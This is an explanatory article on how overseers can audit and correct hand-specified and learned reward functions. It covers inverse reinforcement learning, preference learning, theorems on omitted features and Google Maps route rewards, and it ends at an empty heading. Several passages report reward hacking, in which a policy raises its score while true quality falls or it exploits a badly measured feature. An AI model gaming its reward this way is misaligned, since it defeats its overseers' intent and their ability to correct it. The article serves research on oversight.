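# Hand-specified reward features and learned reward models: which can overseers audit and correct?

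## How a reward is built, and what auditing and correcting it mean

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. A rule called the *reward function* turns the result of the system's actions into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high numbers become more common. Training produces a *policy*, the system's way of choosing an action in a given situation or an answer to a given question. Route planners, robot arms and chatbots can all learn this way. In each case, the reward function shapes the policy even if it doesn't measure what people wanted.

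People build reward functions in two broad ways. They can name the things that matter, measure each one and take a weighted sum, which gives a *feature-based reward*. Or they can train a neural network to reproduce human judgements of good and bad behaviour, without naming any features in advance, which gives a *neural reward model*. Many systems combine the two, for instance by using a neural network to score each item on a named list.

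The difference matters most to the *overseer*, the person responsible for auditing a reward function and correcting it when it is wrong. *Auditing* a reward function means finding out what it rewards, before or after a policy trains on it. A short list of named features looks much easier to audit than a network with millions or billions of parameters, and in some respects it is.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two reasons to examine the reward rather than only watch the policy. First, bad behaviour alone does not show whether the reward was wrong, or whether the reward was fine and training failed to find a policy that scores well on it. Second, they expect goals to stay simpler than the means of reaching them. In an example they take from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger in a strange city cannot predict the driver's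 next turn but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. The second reason is a conjecture, and it helps an overseer only if the goal is in a form that a person can read.

### The list, the grader and the weights

The simplest feature-based reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ is a *feature*, a named and measurable property of behaviour, such as travel time. Each $w$ is a *weight*, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving, where the features might indicate whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights express how a driver trades these things off. The written checklists, or rubrics, used to score some language models' answers have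 the same structure.

An overseer can find a fault in any of three places in such a reward, and it pays to keep them apart.

The reward can respond only to the features on its list. If schools are not on a route planner's list, no choice of weights will make it avoid them unless a listed feature happens to correlate with schools. Something that matters to people but is not on the list is called a *missing feature*, and theorists have proved discouraging results about the damage a missing feature can do.

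The *grader* is whatever measures a feature in a given case. It can be a program that counts turns on a map, a person with a form, or an AI model that reads an answer and decides whether it "states a falsehood". A feature can have the right name and a bad grader. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She trains a vision system to recognise the terrain and builds the reward on its output. Then the robot meets lava, which is not on her list and which the vision system has never seen. The system outputs a meaningless terrain label, so the reward for driving across the lava is arbitrary. The written reward is still "reach the target, avoid grass", and reading it would not reveal how the vision system behaves on lava.

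The weights determine how much of one feature a planner should trade for another. With −1 per minute and −4 for passing a school, it should accept up to four extra minutes to avoid one school. The weights are the part of the reward that a person can read most directly, but they are hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but could not specify a reward for "driving well" with any confidence. They report that engineers often tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Much of the field therefore tries to learn the weights instead.

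### Learning a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs the usual process backwards, from demonstrations of behaviour to a reward that would explain them. Abbeel and Ng's version rests on one piece of algebra. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average is

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's average total for each feature (with later moments counting slightly less). So a learner whose feature totals match the expert's earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the expert's weights are. Nobody has to know them.

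The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin falls below a small tolerance. A mixture of these policies then has nearly the same feature totals as the expert.

The paper states that its guarantee covers the behaviour and not the reward. The final weights may differ from the expert's, so an overseer cannot rely on them to learn what the expert cared about. The guarantee also loosens in proportion to whatever part of the true reward the features cannot express.

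Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same ambiguity. Many sets of weights make a demonstration look optimal, including all zeros, under which every route is as good as every other. Many mixtures of routes also produce the same feature totals. Their way out is to take, among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated totals, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, which expresses no preference beyond what the match requires. That distribution has a simple form:

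$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{path})}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the available paths, so the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals expected under the current weights, adjusts each weight to reduce the difference, and stops when the totals match.

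They tried this on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, with 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and kinds of turn. On trips kept out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that used only expected travel time. The gain is modest, but a person can dispute the learned reward because the method expresses each kind of turn, and a mile of each type of road, in seconds. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later applied IRL to a worldwide road network, with the same caveat that several rewards can produce the same trips.

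All of this relies on an assumption about how behaviour follows from preferences, usually that people do what is best for them, with some noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple assumption of this kind will ever be quite right. For example, an algorithm that assumes people do what is best for them would infer that a taxi driver who takes a slow road out of habit enjoys slow roads. *Misspecification* covers both this kind of error and the more familiar mismatch between the reward function and what people want.

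### Learning a reward from choices

Some behaviour is easy to recognise and hard to demonstrate. Few people could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, but most could say which of two attempts looks better. *Preference learning* infers a reward from choices like that, usually with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}$$

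The chance of choosing A is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 98% if it is higher by 4. This is the same maximum-entropy formula, applied to the case where only two paths exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins.

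Fitting means searching for the $R$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, where only the differences are supervised. Adding 100 to the reward of every possible answer to one question leaves all the predictions unchanged. An overseer can therefore interpret a score of 7 only by comparing it with the score of another answer to the same question.

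People's choices may not fit the formula. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can express. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting then produces the closest approximation the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that occur often in the data. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons people chose to collect. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that learned scores support meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

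The formula works however $R$ computes the reward. $R$ can be a weighted sum of features, as some earlier work on learning from preferences assumed, but Christiano and colleagues used a neural network. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The network learned to predict their picks, the policy trained on the network's rewards, and clips of the policy's new behaviour went back to the contractors. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to reward with a hand-written function.

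*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the usual reward model for language models as a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with an added output that produces a single number. Developers train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, without giving it a list of features, and it doesn't produce a list that an overseer could read.

### A reward that fits one town and fails in the next

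A reward can be readable and still omit something people care about, as an invented example shows. Suppose people value routes at −1 per minute and −4 for passing a school. The designer of a route planner does not think of schools and lists only minutes and turns as features. In the first town, people prefer route A to route B, and weights of −1 per minute and −1 per turn fit that choice. The planner then has to choose between routes C and D in a new town.

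| Route | Minutes | Turns | Passes a school | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (first town) | 10 | 1 | no | −10 | −11 |
| B (first town) | 8 | 4 | yes | −12 | −12 |
| C (new town) | 8 | 1 | yes | −12 | −9 |
| D (new town) | 9 | 4 | no | −9 | −13 |

The fitted reward matches people's judgments about A and B. In the new town, it scores C highest by a wide margin, although C sends the traffic past the school and the true reward scores D highest.

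An overseer who reads the two weights learns that this planner will drive up to a minute longer to avoid a single turn. A person who knows local drivers might find that odd and investigate. An overseer who thinks of schools can also see that neither of the two features on the list covers them. But the weights do not show that the turn weight is as large as it is because of the school on route B. In the first town, turns and schools occurred together, and the fit attributed the effect of schools to turns. This is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that accompanies approval in the training data without being the reason for it.

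More answers to the same question would not help. If a great many people choose between A and B, the true reward and the Bradley–Terry formula imply that 88% of them take A. Write $m$ for the penalty per minute and $t$ for the penalty per turn. Any weights with $3t - 2m = 2$ predict the same 88%, for example a minute at 1 and a turn at 4/3, both at 2, or a minute at 1/2 and a turn at 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this problem is general. With both demonstrations and comparisons, several rewards can remain compatible with the data even when the data are infinite. They add that the ambiguity is harmless when all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome, as they do in the first town.

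An overseer who can adjust only the two weights also cannot sensibly repair this reward. Route C takes less time than D and has fewer turns, so any penalties on minutes and turns favour C. The only weights that still rank A above B and also select D are ones that reward the planner for driving longer.

### Why a neural network does not escape

A neural network trained on the same choices, with only minutes and turns as inputs, can fit any relation between them, but it still can't distinguish two routes that differ only in whether they pass a school. If its input is the whole map, or video from the car, it could in principle learn the true reward, which the two-item list never can. But the data don't single out the school as the reason for the choice, because B also has more turns and a shorter travel time, and perhaps runs through a different part of town. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language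 Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label records which answer won but not which of its qualities decided the matter.

When preference data do not settle which reward a model learns, the random seeds used in training can affect the result. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models on the same human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. The models in each set differed only in the random seeds used for initial training and later fitting. Their accuracy on new examples from the same source was almost equal, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Averaging several models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because they all shared some errors.

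Unlike a random seed, the language model that a reward model is trained from may favour some values over others. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preferences with identical settings, starting from Meta's Llama in one case and Google's Gemma in the other. When scoring one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama versions leaned towards words about individual achievement and the Gemma versions towards words about love and friendship. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and with a third starting point, Alibaba's Qwen, a gap remained even then. In the school example, two planners could learn from the same drivers and still treat schools differently because of the text each was trained on beforehand.

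To handle this ambiguity, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a robot that treats all rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training as equally likely, and plans cautiously where those rewards differ. A route planner built that way would consider both "minutes and turns" and "minutes and schools", find that they differ on C and D, and could ask which was intended. It would still need an input that distinguishes streets with a school from streets without one.

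### Correcting a reward

*Correction*, as the word applies to every case from here on, takes four steps:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. locate the fault in the reward;
3. change the reward;
4. check that the policy's behaviour improves without new faults.

Overseers may learn of the fault when parents in the new town complain, or they can find it earlier with a test that separates two features that usually occur together. For example, routes E and F each take 10 minutes, but E has one turn and passes a school, while F has four turns and no school. The true reward is −14 for E and −10 for F, so nearly everyone would take F. The fitted reward is −11 for E and −14 for F, so a system using it takes E. Asking people to choose between just one such pair of routes before launch would have exposed the fault.

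Dividing a reward into its three parts helps an overseer locate the fault. If traffic is sent past a school, the list could lack a school feature, the grader could be using an old map to score that feature, or the feature's weight could be too small. Each fault needs a different repair. The overseer can look up each part in a feature-based reward, but has to probe a neural reward to find the fault.

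Michaud and colleagues probed a network they had trained to reproduce a simple reward: 1 when an agent in a small grid world reaches and covers a goal block, and 0 otherwise. A map of which pixels affected the output made them suspicious, so they tested the network on pictures they made by hand. When they erased the goal block, the network gave about 1, as if the agent had just reached it. When they added a second goal block, it gave about 0, even though the agent was standing on the first. The network had learned to check whether a goal block was visible anywhere, which gave the right reward on the training pictures. Policies trained on this wrong reward did about as well as policies trained on the right one, even in a grid with two goals, so watching them would not have revealed the fault. It would show only in a different environment, such as one with an object that makes the goals disappear.

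The obvious repair to the route planner, adding the missing feature with the right weight of −4 and changing nothing else, only partly works. A now scores −11 and B −16, which is fine, but C and D tie at −13 because the turn weight still includes the penalty it picked up from the schools. An overseer who checks the repair only on the first town's routes will see it pass.

The better change is to learn the weights again, with comparisons in which turns and schools come apart. Write $s$ for the school penalty. With enough people answering, the three pairs of routes give three equations:

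$$3t + s - 2m = 2 \qquad s - m - 3t = 3 \qquad s - 3t = 4$$

The equations come from A against B, D against C and F against E, and their only solution is $m = 1$, $t = 0$, $s = 4$. Once the feature list is complete, and if people choose as the formula assumes, three well-chosen questions recover the true reward, including that nobody minded the turns. A neural reward model has no feature list to extend and no such short set of equations to solve. Its overseer can collect the same comparisons and retrain it, but must probe it again to find out what it learned from them.

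The last step has to include the policy, because training favors behavior that exploits whatever the new reward measures badly. In *reward hacking*, a policy raises its reward while the quality people care about stalls or falls. If the map marks a school only at its front gate, the corrected planner may learn to send cars along the back fence of the playground. Its scores then improve, and the fault is now in the grader rather than the weights.

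## What goes wrong when a reward omits something that matters

The hypothetical route planner sent traffic past a school because its list of reward features did not include schools. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, the damage from such an omission has no limit if an agent keeps optimising.

### How an optimiser drains what the reward leaves out

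Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, and a person's *true utility* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so she cannot maximize every attribute at once, and each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The agent optimizes a *proxy*, a reward that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. It changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as resources allow.

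The smallest case has two attributes, $x$ and $y$, which share ten units of resources. The true utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, but the proxy is $x$ alone. The agent starts with most of the resources in $y$.

| $x$ (rewarded) | $y$ (omitted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

All ten units are in use, so the agent can raise $x$ only by taking from $y$. The proxy omits $y$, so every such exchange raises the score, however much $y$ it uses up and however little $x$ it yields. A higher score is available as long as any $y$ remains, so the agent can stop only at (10, 0). The same argument proves the paper's first theorem, that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

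The exchange helps the person at first. At (1, 9), moving a little from $y$ to $x$ gains her about three times what she loses, because she has plenty of $y$ and hardly any $x$. The gain and loss are equal at (5, 5). At (9, 1) the loss is three times the gain, but the agent continues. An overseer who watched the score would see it climb steadily from 1 to 10, and a trial that ended halfway would show that people were better off.

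Under the second theorem, a loss is certain when two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below that level. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact for every $u$.) Diminishing returns, as in the square roots above, tend to produce this condition. Second, the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough. Given the first condition, for any utility level and any increasing proxy that omits an attribute, some lower bound is low enough that the agent ends at or below that utility level.

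Both conditions matter. If something stops $y$ from falling below 4, the agent ends at (6, 4) with a utility of 4.45, and the person is better off than at the start. If $x$ and $y$ are perfect substitutes, so utility is $x + y$, draining $y$ does her no harm. Her loss can be unlimited only if utility can fall without limit. With logarithms in place of square roots, utility falls from 3.22 at (5, 5) to −4.6 when $y$ reaches 0.001.

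Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then drops. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have picked.

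### Whether a neural reward model escapes

In these proofs, the proxy can be any continuous function that rises with each attribute it includes, not only a weighted sum. A neural network can compute such a function. If the network's input leaves out $y$, or if its trained output does not change with $y$, the theorem applies to it as it does to a hand-specified list of attributes.

Real reward models may give lower scores when something good increases, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A weaker form of the exchange argument still holds. An attribute that does not affect the score is at risk whenever using it up frees resources for something that does.

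A network may also have learned an attribute only partly. Suppose it scores $\sqrt{x} + w\sqrt{y}$, with $w$ below the correct value of 1. The agent then settles where $y = w^2 x$. If $w = 0.5$, it stops at (8, 2) and utility is 4.24, close to the maximum of 4.47. If $w = 0.1$, utility is 3.46. Even a faint response to $y$ is better than none, so a network that reads the whole input may have an advantage over a feature list that omits $y$.

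Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a milder result that explicitly covers neural reward models, human ratings and rule-based checks. Their agent divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. Although the agent works partly for the true goal and partly for the evaluation, it puts less effort into the unevaluated qualities than the best allocation would. If the two motives count equally in the square-root example, the agent again settles at (8, 2). The theorem measures the loss against the best achievable outcome, so people may still be better off than before training. It does not establish how large the loss is.

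Wang and Huang also propose an audit. Because a neural reward model is differentiable, an overseer can calculate how strongly its score responds to each quality, compare that with how much people value the quality, and predict which qualities the policy will neglect. But someone first has to list the qualities and find a way to measure them, which the neural model was supposed to make unnecessary.

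Some experimental evidence suggests that neural rewards follow the rise and fall in the table. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who optimised against learned reward models. The score kept rising while true quality, as measured by another model used in place of human judges, peaked and then declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same sequence more generally, with high scores accompanying real quality early in training and superficial features later.

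Such a curve does not prove that anything is missing from the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, on which the answers get 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Before optimisation, that answer appears only 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so an overseer who checked only typical answers would find nothing wrong.

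### Freezing, checking and stopping early

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is *impact minimisation*, in which the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the listed attributes as the person does, any gain in the score is a real gain. But the agent must keep a large set of things unchanged when nobody has listed them for it. The rule can also leave the agent with nothing to do, as in the two-attribute case, where holding $y$ at 9 also holds $x$ at 1.

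Alternatively, the person can check the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Checking alone is not enough, because the agent might destroy a lot of $y$ to gain a little $x$ before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from omitted attributes only the resources it turns into listed ones. The person lists the attributes where extra resources would currently increase her utility most. For small enough changes, a higher proxy score then means higher utility. Starting from (1, 9), she would list $x$ and switch the agent off at (5, 5).

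This works only if the agent moves slowly relative to how often the overseer checks. If she first checks when $x$ has reached 9.5, utility is already 3.79, below where it began. She must also remain able to change the proxy or stop the agent, and must know how much she values the attributes she leaves off the list. The remedy therefore suits an overseer who left schools off because the list had to be short, but not one who never thought of them. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in theory, but requires both sets of assumptions.

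A less ambitious option is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures a proxy by how many bits of information it carries about the true reward, a measure that applies to both hand-written feature lists and learned networks. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical, but also that some proxy with few bits can improve on the current situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to make things worse. In the table, that point is at $x = 5$, but it can't be identified from the score.

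### Treating the written reward as evidence

In all of these remedies the agent still takes the reward literally. Inverse reward design, the approach behind the lava example, has it ask what the designer probably meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

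Here $V$ is the true reward that a robot would earn in the design environment by following the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. A candidate becomes likely if a designer who held it could sensibly have written the reward that was written. If the design environment has no lava, $V$ does not depend on the candidate's weight on lava, so that weight stays uncertain.

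The robot plans by sampling likely reward weights and scoring each step with the weights that rate it lowest. If the sampled weights for lava are −5, 0 and +5, it scores a lava square as −5 and walks around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used small simulated maps to compare their cautious method with a robot that took the written reward literally, counting how often each robot touched lava. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the easiest condition, the robot had a ready-made lava indicator whose weight the design map did not determine. In another, it had two sensors that matched on the design map, but on the test map one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably in both conditions, and in the second it went to the target that both sensors identified.

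In two harder conditions, the robot had no lava indicator. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each square, with a different typical pattern for each terrain, and the designer had examples only of dirt, grass and target. When she fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers, the cautious robot still did about as well as in the easy conditions. When she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then rewarded the labels, every method did worse, even though the labels were easier to read than the raw numbers. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, and the labels discarded some of the information that could have shown the terrain was new.

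A robot this cautious will avoid everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will work better than always assuming the worst. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. It offers little protection when the reward omits something that was visible during design. If the design map had contained lava and the written reward had sent the robot through it, the robot would infer that the designer did not mind.

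### When the model of the person is wrong

Inverse reward design relies on an assumption about how people write rewards, while inverse reinforcement learning relies on one about how they act. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the usual assumptions about behaviour can tolerate. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no errors, but *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely, tolerates some. It still leads to a reward with the right optimal policies whatever the pattern of a person's mistakes, as long as she takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes.

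None of the standard assumptions is robust to an error in the *discount rate* (the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay) or in the model of how actions change the world. The results mostly hold when the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features, although a tight enough restriction can rule out the problem cases.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the resulting errors can be. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, no method based on the standard assumptions can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

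A two-step detour shows why. Suppose we change any reward by adding 900 to the first step and subtracting 1,000 from the second. For an algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.9, the changes cancel out, since 0.9 × 1,000 is 900, and the two rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. At a rate of 0.91, the changed reward makes the detour 10 points worse. Larger changes in the same proportion can make this gap arbitrarily large, enough to outweigh everything the person cared about.

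Wrong assumptions about how the world behaves can be just as damaging. In another example, a robot moves on a grid where it may slip diagonally. Two rewards can both favour moves to the right when the robot may slip, yet be exact opposites when it cannot.

These worst cases prove that badly wrong rewards can fit the data, but not that a learning algorithm will usually pick one. A preference for simple rewards might rule out many such rewards. In their longer article, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

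An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They simulated such errors on four grids with lava and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type of error. When the person would have made the same choice anyway, the average harm from assuming too few options equalled the average benefit from assuming too many.

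The results were worst when the robot's list of the person's options wrongly included the best option and left out some she did have. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the list included all her real options, plus some she lacked, including the best one, the average was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6. In the bad cases, the person had picked the less harmful of two poor paths, but it was the worst path on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that she preferred long paths through lava.

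Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that a person had too many options rather than too few. Comparisons carry less risk of mistaking the person's options than demonstrations do, because the person chooses between two known clips, though what they noticed in the clips remains unknown.

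## Google Maps: listed road features, a neural network and one number per road

Google Maps is a real counterpart to the invented route planner. It suggests routes by adding up a reward for each road segment. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (published in 2023 and presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024), Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google learned these rewards from 110 million trips. They compared a weighted sum of listed features, a neural network, and a reward with a separate adjustable number for every segment. The comparison roughly measures how much a list of features misses on real roads.

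### Learning from drivers' trips

The trips came from people using the app's navigation during one two-week period. The researchers dropped trips that contained loops, fitted the map poorly or were unusually long, then trained on some dates and tested on others. The average drive covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments. Each segment's listed features included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

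Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, assumes that a driver weighs many possible routes over the next few segments, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and takes the best route from there on. Looking ten steps ahead gave the most accurate routes. Training adjusts the rewards much as Ziebart and colleagues did. When a segment has its own number, training raises that number if drivers use the segment more than the current rewards predict.

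After training, Google can compute the reward of every segment once and store it. An ordinary search program then finds the route with the highest total reward. Because the search is exact, a bad suggestion points to an error in the rewards or the map. Unlike Michaud and colleagues, the overseer doesn't have to consider whether the policy was at fault.

### What each kind of reward added

All the learned rewards started from a reward that people at Google had tuned by hand. It combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers received it as a finished formula and could not see all the features behind it, so they could not fully read it even though it was written by hand.

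The linear reward learns new weights for the listed features. The small neural network, with two hidden layers of 18 units, can also learn combinations of features, such as a road's narrowness mattering more when it is unpaved. The per-segment numbers start at zero, and a penalty on their size keeps each one there unless changing it makes the model fit the trips sufficiently better.

Barnes and colleagues tested these rewards in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila, Nottingham and Orlando. An exact match means the suggested route and the driver's route agree on every segment. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. The table shows the driving results from the researchers' own algorithm and the number of adjustable values in the worldwide version of each reward.

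| Reward | Adjustable values | Exact matches | Overlap | Likelihood score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.34% | 65.66% | – |
| Hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.74% | 68.23% | – |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.52% | 69.65% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.26% | 69.55% | 3.6 |
| Per-segment | 360 million | 49.26% | 70.95% | 26.7 |
| Neural plus per-segment | 360 million | 50.30% | 70.86% | 2.9 |

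Replacing the linear reward with the network gains 0.74 percentage points (46.26 − 45.52), while replacing it with the per-segment reward gains 3.74 (49.26 − 45.52), about five times as much. The network uses only a road's listed features, whereas a per-segment number can reflect anything that makes the road better or worse than those features suggest. So unlisted or wrongly recorded facts about particular roads seem to have hurt the linear reward more than its being a simple sum did.

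The test used 360,000 trips, so even the 0.74-point difference is much larger than chance would explain. The pattern also held with three older IRL algorithms, where the per-segment reward beat the linear one by 3.8 to 6.1 points and the network never gained more than 1 point. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the per-segment reward gained 4.7 points and the network gained 0.6. For driving, the network did no better than the linear reward on overlap.

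The 3.74 points still don't isolate the effect of missing features, because a per-segment number can also capture effects that the right combination of listed features would have explained. Adding the per-segment numbers to the network, which can already use combinations, is a better test and gains 50.30 − 46.26 = 4.04 points. But a larger network might have extracted more from the same list. The training and test trips also came from the same fortnight, so some of the gain could reflect roadworks that lasted throughout it.

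### A good first choice with bad probabilities

The per-segment reward has by far the worst likelihood score, even though its routes match drivers' routes more often than the network's do. An exact match requires only that the model rank the driver's route first, while the likelihood score depends on the probability the model gave that route and rises steeply as that probability approaches zero. If the scores are averages per trip in natural logarithms, as the study's formulas suggest, a score of 3.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2%, and 26.7 to a few in a trillion.

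A minority of trips can produce such an average. For example, nine trips that score 3 and one that scores 240 average 26.7. The likely cause is that each per-segment number is learned only from traffic on its own road. Suppose the hand-tuned penalty for unpaved roads is too large. The linear reward can reduce it everywhere at once, but the per-segment reward can reduce it only on roads where enough people drove. On a quiet unpaved road, the old penalty remains, and the model assigns almost no probability to a driver going that way. Adding the network, which can learn from all unpaved roads together, lowers the score to 2.9, the best in the table.

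Google Maps needs only the best-scoring route, so it can tolerate bad probabilities, but an overseer could not use them. If the model regularly rates ordinary trips as nearly impossible, a low probability is a poor warning that something is wrong. For this reason, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of learned models of travel, recommends testing the probabilities as well as the top prediction.

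### The gate in Nottingham

In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a useful road as private property because it had a large gate. The hand-tuned reward penalized the road heavily, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through. Training gave the gated segment a large positive number that offset the penalty, and the app then suggested the route drivers preferred.

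The researchers found similar errors by looking at the segments with the largest learned numbers in a region. In Spokane, a segment with a large negative number was blocked by flexible posts, although the map showed the road as drivable. In Syracuse, a segment with a large number was on a road that was only occasionally closed, and the alternative ran through back streets and parking lots. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, likewise recommends examining segments where the learned and hand-tuned rewards differ most.

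An overseer can use this method to audit a list of features. Each scored item, such as a road, gets its own adjustable number, with a penalty for moving away from zero, and the overseer inspects the numbers farthest from zero after training. If drivers avoided streets with schools, a route planner without a school feature would tend to learn negative numbers for those streets. These numbers show where the listed features fail, but a person has to work out the reason, and might do so by plotting the numbers on a map and noticing what the streets have in common.

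The Nottingham reward could already penalise private roads, and it is sensible to avoid roads that are closed. The error was in the map record, which served as the grader here. The learned number offset this error without correcting the record. Suppose the false record adds a penalty equal to ten minutes and training adds a bonus of the same size. If someone later corrects the record, the penalty disappears but the bonus remains, so the reward favours the road too much until the next round of training.

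Tran and colleagues argue that known closures and one-way rules belong in the map of possible routes, not in the reward. A penalty only lowers the reward for using a forbidden road, so a planner may still choose that road when the alternative is bad enough. By the same reasoning, the better repair in Nottingham is to correct the record. In Syracuse, the road is sometimes open and sometimes closed, so no fixed number can be right and the planner needs data on the road's current state.

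It is hard to tell from three chosen examples how reliable this kind of audit is. The study does not report how many of the largest numbers marked errors in the map, or how many errors the method missed.

### What drivers' routes cannot correct

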